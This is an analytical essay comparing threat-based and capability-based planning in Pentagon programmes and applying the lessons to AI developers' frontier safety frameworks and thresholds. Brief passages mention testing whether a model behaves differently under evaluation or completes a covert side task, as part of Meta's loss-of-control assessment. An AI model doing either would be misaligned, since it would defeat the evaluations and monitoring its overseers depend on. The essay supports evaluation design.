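In 2002, just after the 2001 defense review had adopted capabilities-based planning, the Pentagon set up a department-wide library of scenarios, later named Support for Strategic Analysis. The department was officially planning by capabilities while also writing detailed scenarios about named enemies, so the library's failures can't be attributed to either method alone.

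According to *Defense Strategy* (2019), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, Donald Rumsfeld wanted a fair way to compare the services' proposals. In the 1990s each service had used its own assumptions, which tended to favor the forces it already preferred. If the Navy asked for ships and the Air Force for fighters, the secretary could not tell which would help more, and meetings stalled in arguments over whose assumptions were right. Fitzsimmons adds that the founders wanted a wider range of scenarios than Iraq and North Korea.

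For each threat, three offices were supposed to write three documents, each more detailed than the last. The policy office described the conflict, the enemy's abilities and America's aims. The Joint Staff, which works for the top military officers, then wrote a concept of operations that described how US forces would fight and with which major units. Finally, the Pentagon's cost and program analysts produced a Detailed View, which refined the numbers and types of units. The services fed these documents into their own computer models of a campaign and used the results to argue for their budgets. Official guidance said the scenarios were examples and common starting points for analysis, and the forces in them were not requirements.

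The first scenarios also specified variables and alternative settings for them, much as Davis's method recommends. In 2005 the policy office dropped these and shortened the documents. Officials thought the detail encouraged false precision, and nobody had used the variables much. Some participants saw this as giving up, because varying the assumptions had been a main reason for having the library. The range of scenarios still grew. By 2010 the library held dozens, including smaller and irregular conflicts, and planners had arranged some of them into three alternative futures, each about a decade long.

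In 2011, President Obama told the Pentagon to find another $400 billion in savings over ten years. Leaders had to decide which missions they could still afford, which was the kind of question the library was for. But the Joint Staff and the cost analysts, who helped run the library, based their studies on current war plans and operations instead. Many senior officers doubted that the scenarios were valid, and the combinations were too complicated for a meeting of a couple of dozen people. When the leadership finally held a war game, staff put together its scenarios from several sources. Fitzsimmons concludes that the library had little influence on the resulting strategy.

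### What the auditors found

GAO reported that building and approving the Detailed View for a single scenario took one to two years. The services wanted fine detail for their models, and everyone wanted consensus. Detailed Views used up much of the department's analytical capacity and were hard to vary. The cost analysts stopped making them in 2012 (Fitzsimmons dates the decision to 2011). The services still wanted the detail, so some of it moved into the concepts of operations, which then also took longer to write. The Joint Staff gave up on those in 2015. By September 2018 the library had no Detailed View for any threat, and many of its other documents were out of date. Each service updated the documents for itself, so the services' studies were no longer comparable, which had been the original problem.

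The services also used their role in writing the scenarios to get their favored forces into the starting assumptions. They could do this because the rules let them include any unit already in their plans, and the aim was to overwhelm the enemy. A study that starts from the planned force and stays close to it will usually conclude that the planned force is needed. Officials told GAO that the services were reluctant to run or share bolder studies for fear of putting their own forces at risk.

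The services also seldom varied key assumptions. All four, for example, tended to assume that their units would be highly ready for war, although they were reporting readiness problems that would take four years or more to fix. The few tests that leaders ordered were useful. The Air Force examined different rates of buying F-35 fighters and found that it could reduce risk by keeping its rate steady instead of raising it, and spending the savings on munitions. Service officials said that without orders they rarely assigned their few analysts to such questions, because they could change only a small part of the budget in any year.

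GAO found that the library had led to no significant changes in forces or spending. The Pentagon accepted all three of GAO's recommendations, but asked GAO to acknowledge that the process had been poorly implemented and was not fundamentally unsound. The Pentagon also said that the services routinely varied their assumptions in internal studies. GAO replied that important assumptions remained untested.

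Much of the audit rests on interviews with officials, and two of the three offices responsible for the library had already abandoned it, so some of the interviewees were opposed to it. But the Pentagon had itself complained of weaknesses in its analytical foundation in its 2016 guidance, and Fitzsimmons, who wanted to revive the library, describes most of the same faults. The Pentagon's defense is also weaker than it sounds, because a process that needs rival services to agree on thousands of details is likely to go badly wherever someone tries it.

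AI evaluators could repeat both mistakes. A threat scenario that takes two years to approve would describe models that nobody uses any more. A developer that writes the scenarios for testing its own model has an interest in the result, much as the services did, except that it benefits from assuming a weak attacker. It could, for instance, assume that the attacker has no other software tools or gives up after one attempt. Evaluators can guard against this by changing such assumptions one at a time and publishing how each change affects the verdict.

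### The case for keeping scenarios

None of the library's main critics wanted to abolish scenarios. All four services told GAO that they still needed them, and GAO recommended that the Pentagon update them and require the services to test key assumptions. After the cost analysts withdrew, one of the Navy's most senior analysts wrote that the department had gone backward and was basing big decisions on separate studies, if it used analysis at all. Fitzsimmons considers the common baseline the library's greatest success and credits it with building expertise and working relationships as well as data.

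Scenarios also help planners set priorities. Planners with a particular war in mind have to consider distance, terrain, warning time and supplies, and can see which shortage would matter first. Mazarr and colleagues warn that without a link to a specific threat, an organization can more easily call its existing forces essential, so requirements may grow. Their warning and Kanter's comparison of Eisenhower and Kennedy both suggest that a short list of threats can help keep requirements from growing. It doesn't help if planners exaggerate the threats on the list, as they did with the missile gap.

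People can also see when a specific scenario turns out to be wrong. Anyone could compare the two-war standard with the deployments to Haiti and the Balkans, just as analysts could compare missile forecasts with photographs. If the Pentagon had promised only to be ready for a wide range of challenges, its mistakes would have been much harder to identify. Publishing specific threat scenarios exposes AI developers to the same kind of criticism, which is a good reason to ask them to do it.

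A longer list gives up some of these benefits. Mazarr and colleagues point out that planning for several alternative futures can inflate requirements, because the force has to do well in all of them, and can make it hard to set priorities. Their solution is to have a small team constantly produce rough scenarios, from which senior leaders pick three or four for closer study. Fitzsimmons likewise wants detailed scenarios for designing particular programs and quick, informal ones for big strategic choices. Evaluators could similarly sketch many attacks quickly and build detailed tests for only a few. This seems better than either a fixed pair of scenarios or a complete library, though neither proposal comes with evidence that it works.

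### What the cases cannot show

Mazarr and colleagues state that no objective measure can show that one planning process is better than another. They relied on history and conversations with planners, and the other accounts have similar limits. It is often unclear whether the scenarios affected any decisions. Cohen finds that budget cuts drove decisions more than events abroad did, at least in the short run. The Pentagon's 2016 guidance attributed the large shifts in resources since the Cold War to wars and budget cuts, not to the scenario library. If money determined the size of the force, a shortage of troops in the Balkans is little evidence of the scenarios' quality.

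Rivalry between the services might have spoiled any planning method, so it would be a mistake to blame scenarios for all the gaming that went on around them. Fitzsimmons describes a study by Laurence Lynn and Richard Smith, who compared Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who brought formal analysis to the Pentagon in the 1960s, with Melvin Laird, who managed the department very differently a few years later. They found that both men had limited influence over weapons, which they gained by intervening personally in particular projects. Kanter compared McNamara with his predecessors and also found that the new methods had not ended the old bureaucratic battles.

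The choice of cases is also biased, because people remember badly wrong forecasts, such as the missile gap, more than accurate ones, such as the estimate for medium-range missiles. Davis also noted that preparing for a war can prevent it, so a scenario that never comes true was not necessarily a bad one.

Planners used a wider range of scenarios after 2002, but gaps remained. Mazarr and colleagues note that the Pentagon's most recent efforts to size its forces had not addressed Russia or the Islamic State. By then planners were mixing threats, capabilities and budgets, so the omission cannot be blamed on threat-based or capability-based planning alone.

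## The record of military planning from capabilities

In 2001 the Pentagon made capabilities-based planning official policy, and from 2003 to 2025 it reviewed requests for new weapons through a process based on it. This process is easier to judge than the scenario library because every request produced a document that auditors could count.

### How an enemy might fight

The 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review argued that the United States could not know which country or group would threaten it decades later, but could anticipate what an enemy might be able to do. Planners were therefore to think more about how an adversary might fight than about who it might be or where the war would happen. They could prepare for missile attacks on airfields, for example, without deciding who would launch them. The review also called for a list of the abilities that American forces would need against enemies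 who relied on surprise and deception.

Fitzsimmons, who later wrote the history of the scenario library, complained in 2007 that it was unclear whether capabilities-based planning was based on America's capabilities or the enemy's. The Pentagon had reorganized much of its work around this kind of planning but still had no official definition of it. The word "capability" was also unclear, because people used it for an objective, such as taking a hill, for the tasks involved, such as firing and maneuvering, and for the infantry company that would do them. In 2004 officials tried to define the word in a single sentence that combined effects, standards, conditions, means, ways and tasks, but Fitzsimmons thought this made the confusion worse.

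Using "capability" to mean both a task and the forces that perform it made it easier for a service to present what it wanted to buy as the need. If the capability is taking the hill, planners can compare infantry with artillery or helicopters, but if it is an infantry company, the choice is already made and the money goes to the service that owns the infantry.

AI evaluators use the word "capability" just as loosely. "Cyber capability" can mean breaking into a hardened network, which is roughly how OpenAI defines its Critical threshold, or a skill such as evading detection, which Irregular's small tasks measure. Two developers who both report on cyber capability may therefore have measured different things.

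### From a gap to a requirement

Under the Pentagon's older system, each service developed weapons to counter specific threats and followed its own view of strategy. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) reports that the resulting weapons duplicated each other, could not work together or left important gaps. Rumsfeld complained in a 2002 memo that the system required things it shouldn't and failed to require things it should.

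In 2003 the Pentagon replaced it with the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which all the services shared. The sponsor of a new weapon, usually one of the services, had to identify a missing ability before proposing a machine.

If the Air Force wanted to get better at rescuing stranded troops at night and in bad weather, its staff first compared what rescue crews had to do with what they could do to identify the gap. They also asked whether better training or organization could close the gap without new equipment. They then wrote an initial capabilities document, which described the gap and ranked possible solutions. An official on the Joint Staff, known as the gatekeeper, decided how much review the proposal needed and which specialist board should lead it. Important proposals went to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' second-ranking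 officers and chaired by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If the council agreed that the need was real, it "validated" the document.

The Air Force would next compare alternatives, such as a new helicopter and an upgraded one, by effectiveness, cost and risk. It would describe its choice in a second document, with minimum figures for features such as range and payload. The council had to validate that document too before full development began. A third document followed before production.

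GAO's *DOD Weapon Systems* (2011) describes the council's review of a rescue helicopter in fiscal year 2010. The Pentagon had canceled an earlier program over cost concerns. The council used the process as intended, approving changes to the helicopter's range, speed, payload, cabin space and protection to make the replacement cheaper.

However, the first document contained no cost or schedule, so the council decided whether a need was real before it knew the price. It also considered proposals one at a time. Unlike Davis's version of capabilities-based planning, JCIDS left the budget out when the Pentagon decided what it needed.

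### What the council approved

For its 2008 audit, GAO looked at 203 important proposals submitted since 2003, of which 90 were initial documents and 113 were the second kind. The council had validated 140, 57 were still under review, and six were inactive because their sponsors had not resubmitted them after reviewers returned them. GAO found no proposal that had completed the process and been turned down.

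This does not prove that bad proposals got through. Reviewers returned some for better analysis, and a sponsor who expected a hard review might never have submitted a weak idea. The council also did not rank the proposals it approved against each other. Officials told GAO that they set priorities only among features within a single proposal. For instance, the Special Forces Command wanted to land V-22 aircraft on a fast transport ship that the Navy had proposed. The council agreed that this was a valid requirement, but adding it would have meant a major redesign and a delay of several years, so the council approved the ship without that feature and asked for a study.

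The services also still dominated the process, sponsoring 60 of the 90 initial proposals. The combatant commands, which plan and carry out operations, sponsored 12. The Joint Staff and the specialist boards together sponsored 11, and other defense agencies sponsored the remaining seven. The Air Force and Army each had several hundred people working on capabilities, according to their officials, while most of the boards had 12 or fewer. The studies behind one proposal could cost several million dollars, and officials from several commands said that to get anything approved, they had to find a service with a similar need.

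Planning from capabilities had some good results. When the Navy proposed a precision landing system for its aircraft carriers, the board in charge noticed that the Air Force had a similar need and that one proposal could serve both. The approach was less successful with drones. The Army and Air Force were buying similar aircraft from the same manufacturer under separate contracts, and were struggling to agree on common requirements.

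Validation took eight to ten months on average. This figure is probably too low, because it covers only finished reviews. First documents that the council had validated took 319 days on average, while those still under review had already been there for an average of 433 days. Sponsors could also spend a year or more preparing a proposal, so two years or more could pass between a sponsor noticing a gap and the council agreeing that it existed.

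The delay also affected coverage, because a need could be on the broad list of capabilities and still be two years from approval. The policy was meant to prepare the military for a wide range of surprises, but in 2005, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon set up a separate channel for urgent needs because lives depended on faster answers. The Army bypassed the normal process to buy a $2 billion satellite communications network for its troops there, and so also avoided most of the usual oversight.

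### Did the method inflate the requirements?

According to GAO, the estimated cost of finishing the Pentagon's major weapon programs rose by 130% between fiscal years 2000 and 2007, while annual funding for developing and buying weapons rose by 67%. The yearly figures make the case for blaming capabilities-based planning, which became policy in 2001, much weaker.

| Fiscal year | Annual funding ($ billions) | Cost of finishing major programs ($ billions) | Years of funding needed |
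|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 94 | 403 | 4.3 |
| 2002 | 111 | 367 | 3.3 |
| 2003 | 137 | 716 | 5.2 |
| 2004, when JCIDS began to take effect | 148 | 780 | 5.3 |
| 2007 | 160 | 927 | 5.8 |

About 60% of the increase had happened by 2003, and the cost almost doubled between 2002 and 2003. JCIDS can't have caused that rise, most of which must have come from programs that the old system had approved. Costs rose another 29% between 2003 and 2007, while funding rose 17%, so JCIDS did not fix the problem and may have made it slightly worse.

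These totals are also a poor measure of requirements. They are not adjusted for inflation, and they rise when an existing program costs more than expected, even if nobody has asked for anything new. The number of programs is a little more informative. It rose from 77 to 93 after JCIDS began, though the country was also fighting two wars and had more money to spend.

The 2011 audit is a better test of whether the trouble was a missing instruction, because by then Congress had written into law that the council should help set priorities, and GAO had recommended the same thing. GAO found that the council still did not rank requirements across programs. Sponsors ranked the gaps within their own proposals, but in ways that nobody could compare. One numbered its gaps from 1 to 10, and another labeled half of its gaps high priority and the other half medium.

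The council was also reluctant to give up requirements. In fiscal year 2010 it reviewed 15 programs whose costs had grown substantially, and it did not relax any key requirement. It had a reasonable excuse, since the Pentagon said that requirements were not the main cause of the growth, and most of the programs were already in production, when a change might have saved little. One program, a set of satellite communications terminals, was still in development, and the council concluded that its requirements were unaffordable. Even then, it asked for alternatives and did not immediately drop any requirements.

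Incentives explain this behavior fairly well, because a ranking would have put some voting member's program last. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel and former Pentagon official, described the council as a place where the service vice chiefs agreed to support each other's requirements. Gunzinger now works for an institute of the Air & Space Forces Association, so he is not neutral, but his account fits the lack of rejections.

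The council also had little power over money. Validating a requirement helped a service that wanted to buy something, but a service could easily ignore a requirement it didn't want to fund. For example, the council recorded the Air Force's commitment to pay in full for its part of the landing system, but the Air Force funded only about 30% of the estimate in each of the next two years.

Weak prioritization and the services' incentives explain more of the inflation than capability-based planning does. The older, threat-based system had the same sponsors and many of the same faults. But capability-based planning probably made requests harder to refuse, because it removed the benchmark of a named enemy. A service can always describe something useful that it cannot yet do, so only a budget or a ranking can then stop the list from growing. The Pentagon included neither in the step where it approved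 needs.

An AI developer could easily set up the same arrangement. If each risk team proposes its own tests and a committee of team leaders approves them one by one, the leaders have good reason to approve everything. A fixed testing budget would help, because a new test would have to displace an old one. But developers, unlike the services, benefit from a short list, so a developer that sets its own budget could use it as an excuse to test too little.

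### Deriving capabilities from scenarios

Emergency planners in the United States combined the two methods in the same years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, federal officials wrote 15 national planning scenarios. Most were terrorist attacks, such as a nuclear explosion and the release of anthrax, but others included a major earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The planners worked out which tasks each scenario would require, then derived a list of target capabilities that the country's governments and emergency services should have between them. The 2007 edition listed 37 capabilities, including evacuating people and treating a sudden surge of patients.

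The scenarios came first and were used to generate the list, but nobody was supposed to prepare only for those 15 events. Hospitals that can treat a surge of patients can do it after an earthquake or an anthrax attack, and probably after a disaster that no one wrote down. People can also check the reason for each item on the list. If a mayor asks why a city needs a stock of antibiotics, planners can point to the anthrax scenario, and if experts later decide that the scenario is unrealistic, they know which requirements to reconsider. In JCIDS, by contrast, a sponsor could more easily defend a capability as generally useful.

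But a list of capabilities drawn from scenarios has the same gaps as the scenarios. Many of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks, so the planners probably thought hardest about the capabilities needed against terrorism. The list also doesn't specify how much of each capability a place needs, and a rural county can't sensibly prepare for a nuclear explosion in the same way as New York City.

Listing a danger does not guarantee readiness for it either. The scenarios already included a major hurricane when Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005, and the response was still disastrous. Katrina is weak evidence about whether the method works, because officials had only just begun to use the list. Similarly, an AI developer could have a test for every scenario and still run the tests badly or ignore the results.

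This seems a better model for evaluators than JCIDS. An evaluator would write a varied set of attack scenarios, identify the abilities they have in common, test those abilities, and record which scenario justified each test. Someone would still have to look for abilities that none of the scenarios required.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of capabilities-based planning can argue that JCIDS was a poor version of it. Fitzsimmons argued much of this in 2007, while also criticizing the Pentagon's vagueness. He thought the approach consisted of four sensible principles: prepare for a wider range of missions, plan for all the services together, judge choices by how much they reduce the risk to the country, and consider training and organization as well as equipment. Like Hicks, he denied that capabilities-based planning had replaced threat-based planning.

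He also expected the main obstacle to be organizational. The services wrote the budgets and employed most of the analysts, and their shares of the defense budget had stayed stable for decades, through very different wars and levels of spending. Neither the end of the Cold War nor the attacks of 2001 had changed those shares much, so a new planning method was unlikely to change them.

Fitzsimmons acknowledged that some of the difficulty comes from the method itself. Many military assets serve several missions, so planners can't easily say what any one mission costs. A Predator drone both gathers intelligence and fires missiles, and there is no obvious way to divide its price between the two. Considering more missions makes the problem worse and requires more analysts. AI evaluators have the same difficulty when they try to estimate how much risk one skill adds.

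In its 2008 reply to GAO, the Pentagon defended JCIDS by arguing that it was never meant to be the main way of setting priorities, which were also set through budgeting, the acquisition system and the commanders' own lists of urgent gaps. This is the weaker of its two arguments, since GAO pointed out that the Pentagon had established JCIDS as its principal process for identifying and prioritizing joint needs. The Pentagon also said that many of the services' proposals answered gaps that the commands had identified, so counting sponsors understated the commands' influence. That point is fair, and GAO partly accepted it.

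The Army provides some evidence that planning by capability can include rejecting requirements. By 2011 it had sorted its programs into 17 portfolios, such as aviation and air defense, and used reviews of each one to confirm, change or end requirements and to move money between them. The Pentagon's acquisition chief cited this as an example for the other services. An Army official said he had repeatedly asked the Joint Staff for priorities across the services and never got them, so the Army used its own. The Army had one budget and someone in charge, so it could set priorities that a council of rival services could not.

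JCIDS does not show that capability lists always grow out of control. But if the method works only with a firm budget, clear priorities and an authority that can overrule the participants, as its defenders say, then an organization that lacks these should expect something like JCIDS.

### Ranking problems instead

By 2025 JCIDS had few supporters. In *Required to Fail*, a Hudson Institute report, Patt and Greenwalt wrote that validating requirements took over 800 days. They called for abolishing JCIDS without further study and argued that the budget process could do its useful work better. Their figure is almost three times GAO's average from 2008, but the two may not cover the same stages, so it isn't clear how much slower the process had become.

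On August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to abolish JCIDS within 120 days. The memo became public when NewSpace Nexus published it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025). The version the Pentagon posted, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated November 7, so the abolition can appear to have happened in either month.

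Under the new arrangement, each service validates its own requirements unless the law requires otherwise. The council no longer reviews the services' documents. Every year it draws up a ranked list of "Key Operational Problems" facing the whole military, along with the capability gaps behind them. A new board, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, picks problems from the top of the list and recommends money from a special reserve to solve them. A separate group works with industry and runs experiments on possible solutions. In exceptional cases, the board can also single out a service's requirement for change or termination.

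This addresses two of the faults GAO found, since the council now has to rank operational problems and the ranking is tied to funding. It also moves planning back toward the threat end of the range, because an operational problem is more specific than a capability, though it need not be a full scenario with a named enemy. But it returns most decisions to the services, whose separate interests JCIDS was supposed to overcome. How well the ranking restrains them will depend partly on the size of the reserve, because a service can still spend the rest of its budget on its own priorities.

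Gunzinger thought the new system was clearly better than JCIDS but worried that it gave no role to the Pentagon's policy office, which writes the National Defense Strategy. The November memo does not mention that office, although the problems are supposed to follow from the strategy. Greenwalt was pleased with the order, which closely followed his recommendations, but warned against recreating the old system's bad practices.

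Bertuca (2026) reported in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* that the Pentagon had formally put a detailed replacement into effect by the end of January 2026. This was about six weeks after the deadline set in August but within the one set in November. The special reserve was due to start with the fiscal year 2027 budget.

Early reviews of the services' part are mixed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, compared the services' reform plans with the practices of leading companies. The plans gave users and other interested parties a say in decisions, but fell short on developing weapons in repeated small steps and on letting the managers of a group of programs make trade-offs among those programs. GAO attributed the shortfalls partly to the services' hesitancy to give those managers full power, and partly to the difficulty of joining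 requirements, budgets and purchasing, which had long been separate.

It is too early to tell whether the new system produces better weapons, because new weapons take an average of 12 years to reach the troops. GAO expects that average to rise, since some programs have delayed intermediate steps without moving their delivery dates. Any delays in the next few years will mostly be in programs that started under JCIDS.

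The argument over who should control requirements has also continued. In 2006, a Pentagon-sponsored panel proposed replacing JCIDS with a process led by the combatant commands, in which the services would compete to offer solutions. *Accelerating the Fielding of Capabilities for Combatant Commands* (Tran, 2026) argues for putting a combatant commander in charge of a problem once the council has identified it and money is available.

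## How AI safety frameworks choose what to test

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. Each framework describes which catastrophic dangers a developer looks for, what level of danger calls for action, and what the developer will then do. Twelve companies had published one by the time the research group SaferAI reviewed them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The frameworks show what companies say they will do, but companies don't always do it. For example, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

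### From a catastrophe to a hacking puzzle

Meta comes closest to pure threat-based design. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2 of its policy, April 2026) starts with catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. Experts then work out threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome and list the "enabling capabilities" a model would need to contribute.

One of the outcomes is a cyberattack, made cheaper or easier by AI, that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the scenario, someone breaks into an organization with security typical for its kind and steals its secrets or demands a ransom, much more cheaply or quickly than would be possible without frontier AI. The enabling capabilities include carrying out a whole intrusion undetected, writing personalized deceptive emails on a massive scale, and creating malware that common security software doesn't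 detect.

Meta starts with simple hacking challenges rather than this scenario. Each challenge has one target and few defenses, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and can stop testing. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and holds back the planned deployment until it has run harder tests, such as an attack on a network of several machines with standard defenses. A model would keep the high rating if, for example, it completed one such attack within ten attempts without setting off an alarm.

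The first gate is more sensitive than it looks, because a model that succeeds on only 13% of single attempts will reach 75% over ten if the attempts are independent and the challenges equally hard. But the challenges do not cover every ability in the scenario. Meta's examples are breaking into one vulnerable machine and solving a puzzle from a past hacking competition, and neither involves deceiving a person. A model that was poor at puzzles but excellent at writing deceptive emails could therefore avoid further testing at this gate, although Meta looks at phishing separately when it assesses fraud. Because Meta uses a simpler capability test to decide which models get a more demanding threat-based one, any gap in the first test's coverage carries over to the second.

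Meta also requires every outcome on the list to be catastrophic, unachievable without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Someone must also be able to describe a way it could happen that testers can simulate. This last condition keeps the testing practical, but it excludes any danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

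For loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, Meta uses a different method that is much closer to capability-based design. Because it thinks many of the resulting catastrophes are unforeseeable, Meta considers how people might lose the ability to evaluate a model before release or monitor it afterwards, rather than trying to list the catastrophes themselves. It then tests for related abilities, such as whether the model can behave differently under evaluation or complete a side task without spoiling its main one. Meta changed methods where it could no longer describe the harm, which suggests that threat-based design works poorly for dangers with no clear attacker and little history.

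### The "uniquely enable" test

Meta (2025) originally set a higher threshold for a model's contribution. It would stop development only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. The company reasoned that each scenario described an essential step toward a catastrophe, so if the model did not uniquely enable that step, the step would remain a barrier and nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe.

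*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that Meta's test of whether a model uniquely enables an attack defines risk relative to existing capabilities instead of absolute harm. If two companies release models that can each guide a criminal through the same attack, neither model uniquely enables it, because the criminal could use the other one. Neither company would have to stop, even though the barrier that Meta's argument relies on would be gone. The objection is weaker for release than for development, because Meta already rated a model "high" if it gave significant uplift without enabling a whole scenario, and said it would not release such a model until it had reduced the risk.

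In version 2, Meta made "substantially contribute to" its main standard. A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is a material factor, and uniquely enables it if it is "an essential controlling factor".

Meta also changed the baseline, which may matter as much. In 2025, Meta counted an outcome as new if nobody could achieve it with existing tools, which could include other companies' AI. Under that rule, each dangerous model on the market would have made the next one look less dangerous. Meta now compares the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI. But it still defines uplift studies (its trials with people) as comparisons with a group that may use existing AI models, so a study could find almost no uplift from a model that is very dangerous by the new baseline.

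At the same time, Meta made the consequences of reaching a threshold milder. It changed the label on its critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and on its high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than the labels suggest, because the 2025 version also let Meta proceed once it had reduced the risk to moderate. Still, a model now reaches a threshold more easily, and the default response is weaker.

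### Anthropic's thresholds and the duty to look for gaps

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons fall in the middle of the range. They appear in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds.

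Both thresholds specify an actor and an outcome, and the higher one also identifies scarce expertise as the bottleneck. But Anthropic specifies neither the steps of an attack nor the tests. It says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more demanding. For each threshold, the company had to map the most likely and consequential combinations of attacker, route, bottleneck and harm, and make the case that no untested threat model carried substantial risk. Testers then had to show that the model lacked the necessary skills, even without its safety training and with the extra tools a realistic attacker would have. If Anthropic could not make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

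That rule put the burden of proof on anyone claiming the model was safe, and it addressed blind spots directly. Its weakness was that it depended heavily on what Anthropic itself found convincing.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain how Anthropic chose which threats to assess, describe those threats, present the test evidence, and estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. It must cover at least the threats listed in the policy. Outsiders can check compliance more easily because they can see whether a report contains these things, but Anthropic no longer has to argue that nothing important is missing.

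### Why the thresholds proved ambiguous

Tests can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than that it is safe, so a model may spend a long time in a gray area below a threshold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic in February 2026, the month it rewrote its policy. After extensive evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the company could not confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. It expected that ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

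The threshold for automated AI research was ambiguous for a different reason. Anthropic had trouble deciding what to measure. In 2025 the threshold had two levels. A model reached the first if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the second if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February rewrite replaced both with one level, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

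Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. A model now crosses it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress reaches twice both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to it, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

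In its July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept AI progress at its old pace, even if progress would have been half as fast without them. It excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The rule is easier to apply as a result, but the company still has to judge how much of any acceleration comes from automation and how much from extra staff or computing power, which a test of a single model can't determine. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

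Vague thresholds matter more when a company has more to lose by declaring them crossed, because it can decide a doubtful case in its own favor without saying anything false. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, since this would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic reduced the incentive by dropping its implied promise to pause. This makes it easier for the company to admit to a high risk, but the admission also commits it to less.

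### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from areas of capability and focuses on three, including biology and chemistry. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability qualifies only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring a danger to be measurable has much the same drawback as Meta's requirement that testers can simulate it.

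In cybersecurity, OpenAI starts from the capability, tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and then sets a Critical threshold that specifies no attacker. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at that level, and by September 1 it had confirmed that Astra was. Warning people before it was certain was a sensible way for OpenAI to handle a threshold defined by a description instead of a score.

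OpenAI has made its threshold for AI self-improvement more precise. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework that sets this threshold.

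Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, uses Critical Capability Levels. Zhang found that in version 3.0, DeepMind's main concern for weapons of mass destruction is attackers with low to medium resources. The weapons threshold broadly specifies the type of attacker but, like Anthropic's, doesn't fix the sequence of steps the attacker would take. DeepMind first runs early-warning evaluations, then assesses the model's capabilities more fully, identifies the risks and decides whether they are acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025).

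DeepMind also based its choice of safeguards on its assumptions about attackers. It reasoned that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons were unlikely to be able to steal the model. In 2026 it nevertheless raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The same update introduced Tracked Capability Levels, at which DeepMind starts assessing and reducing a risk that has become significant but is not yet critical.

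All four companies mix the two designs. Meta's cyber scenarios are the most threat-based and OpenAI's cyber threshold is the most capability-based, with Anthropic's and DeepMind's weapons thresholds in between. The choice of design seems to depend on the danger at least as much as on the company. All four describe human attackers when they write about biological weapons, and OpenAI's include a "novice" with a basic technical background. When they write about automated research or loss of control, they mostly describe the model or the pace of progress. This is probably because experts have long studied who might build a biological weapon and what stops them, while models that act against their developers are a recent problem.

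### What European and American rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI pushes developers toward threat-based design. Companies that sign it have to consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also have to look for other large-scale risks and write scenarios for each one they identify, but they can decide how many are appropriate and how detailed to make them.

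In the United States, draft guidance from the standards agency NIST recommends that developers of powerful models write threat profiles describing who might misuse a model and how. The guidance is voluntary and covers only misuse, not a model acting on its own. Its profiles are therefore closer to the threat scenarios of military planning than the European scenarios are, which can also describe accidents and loss of control.

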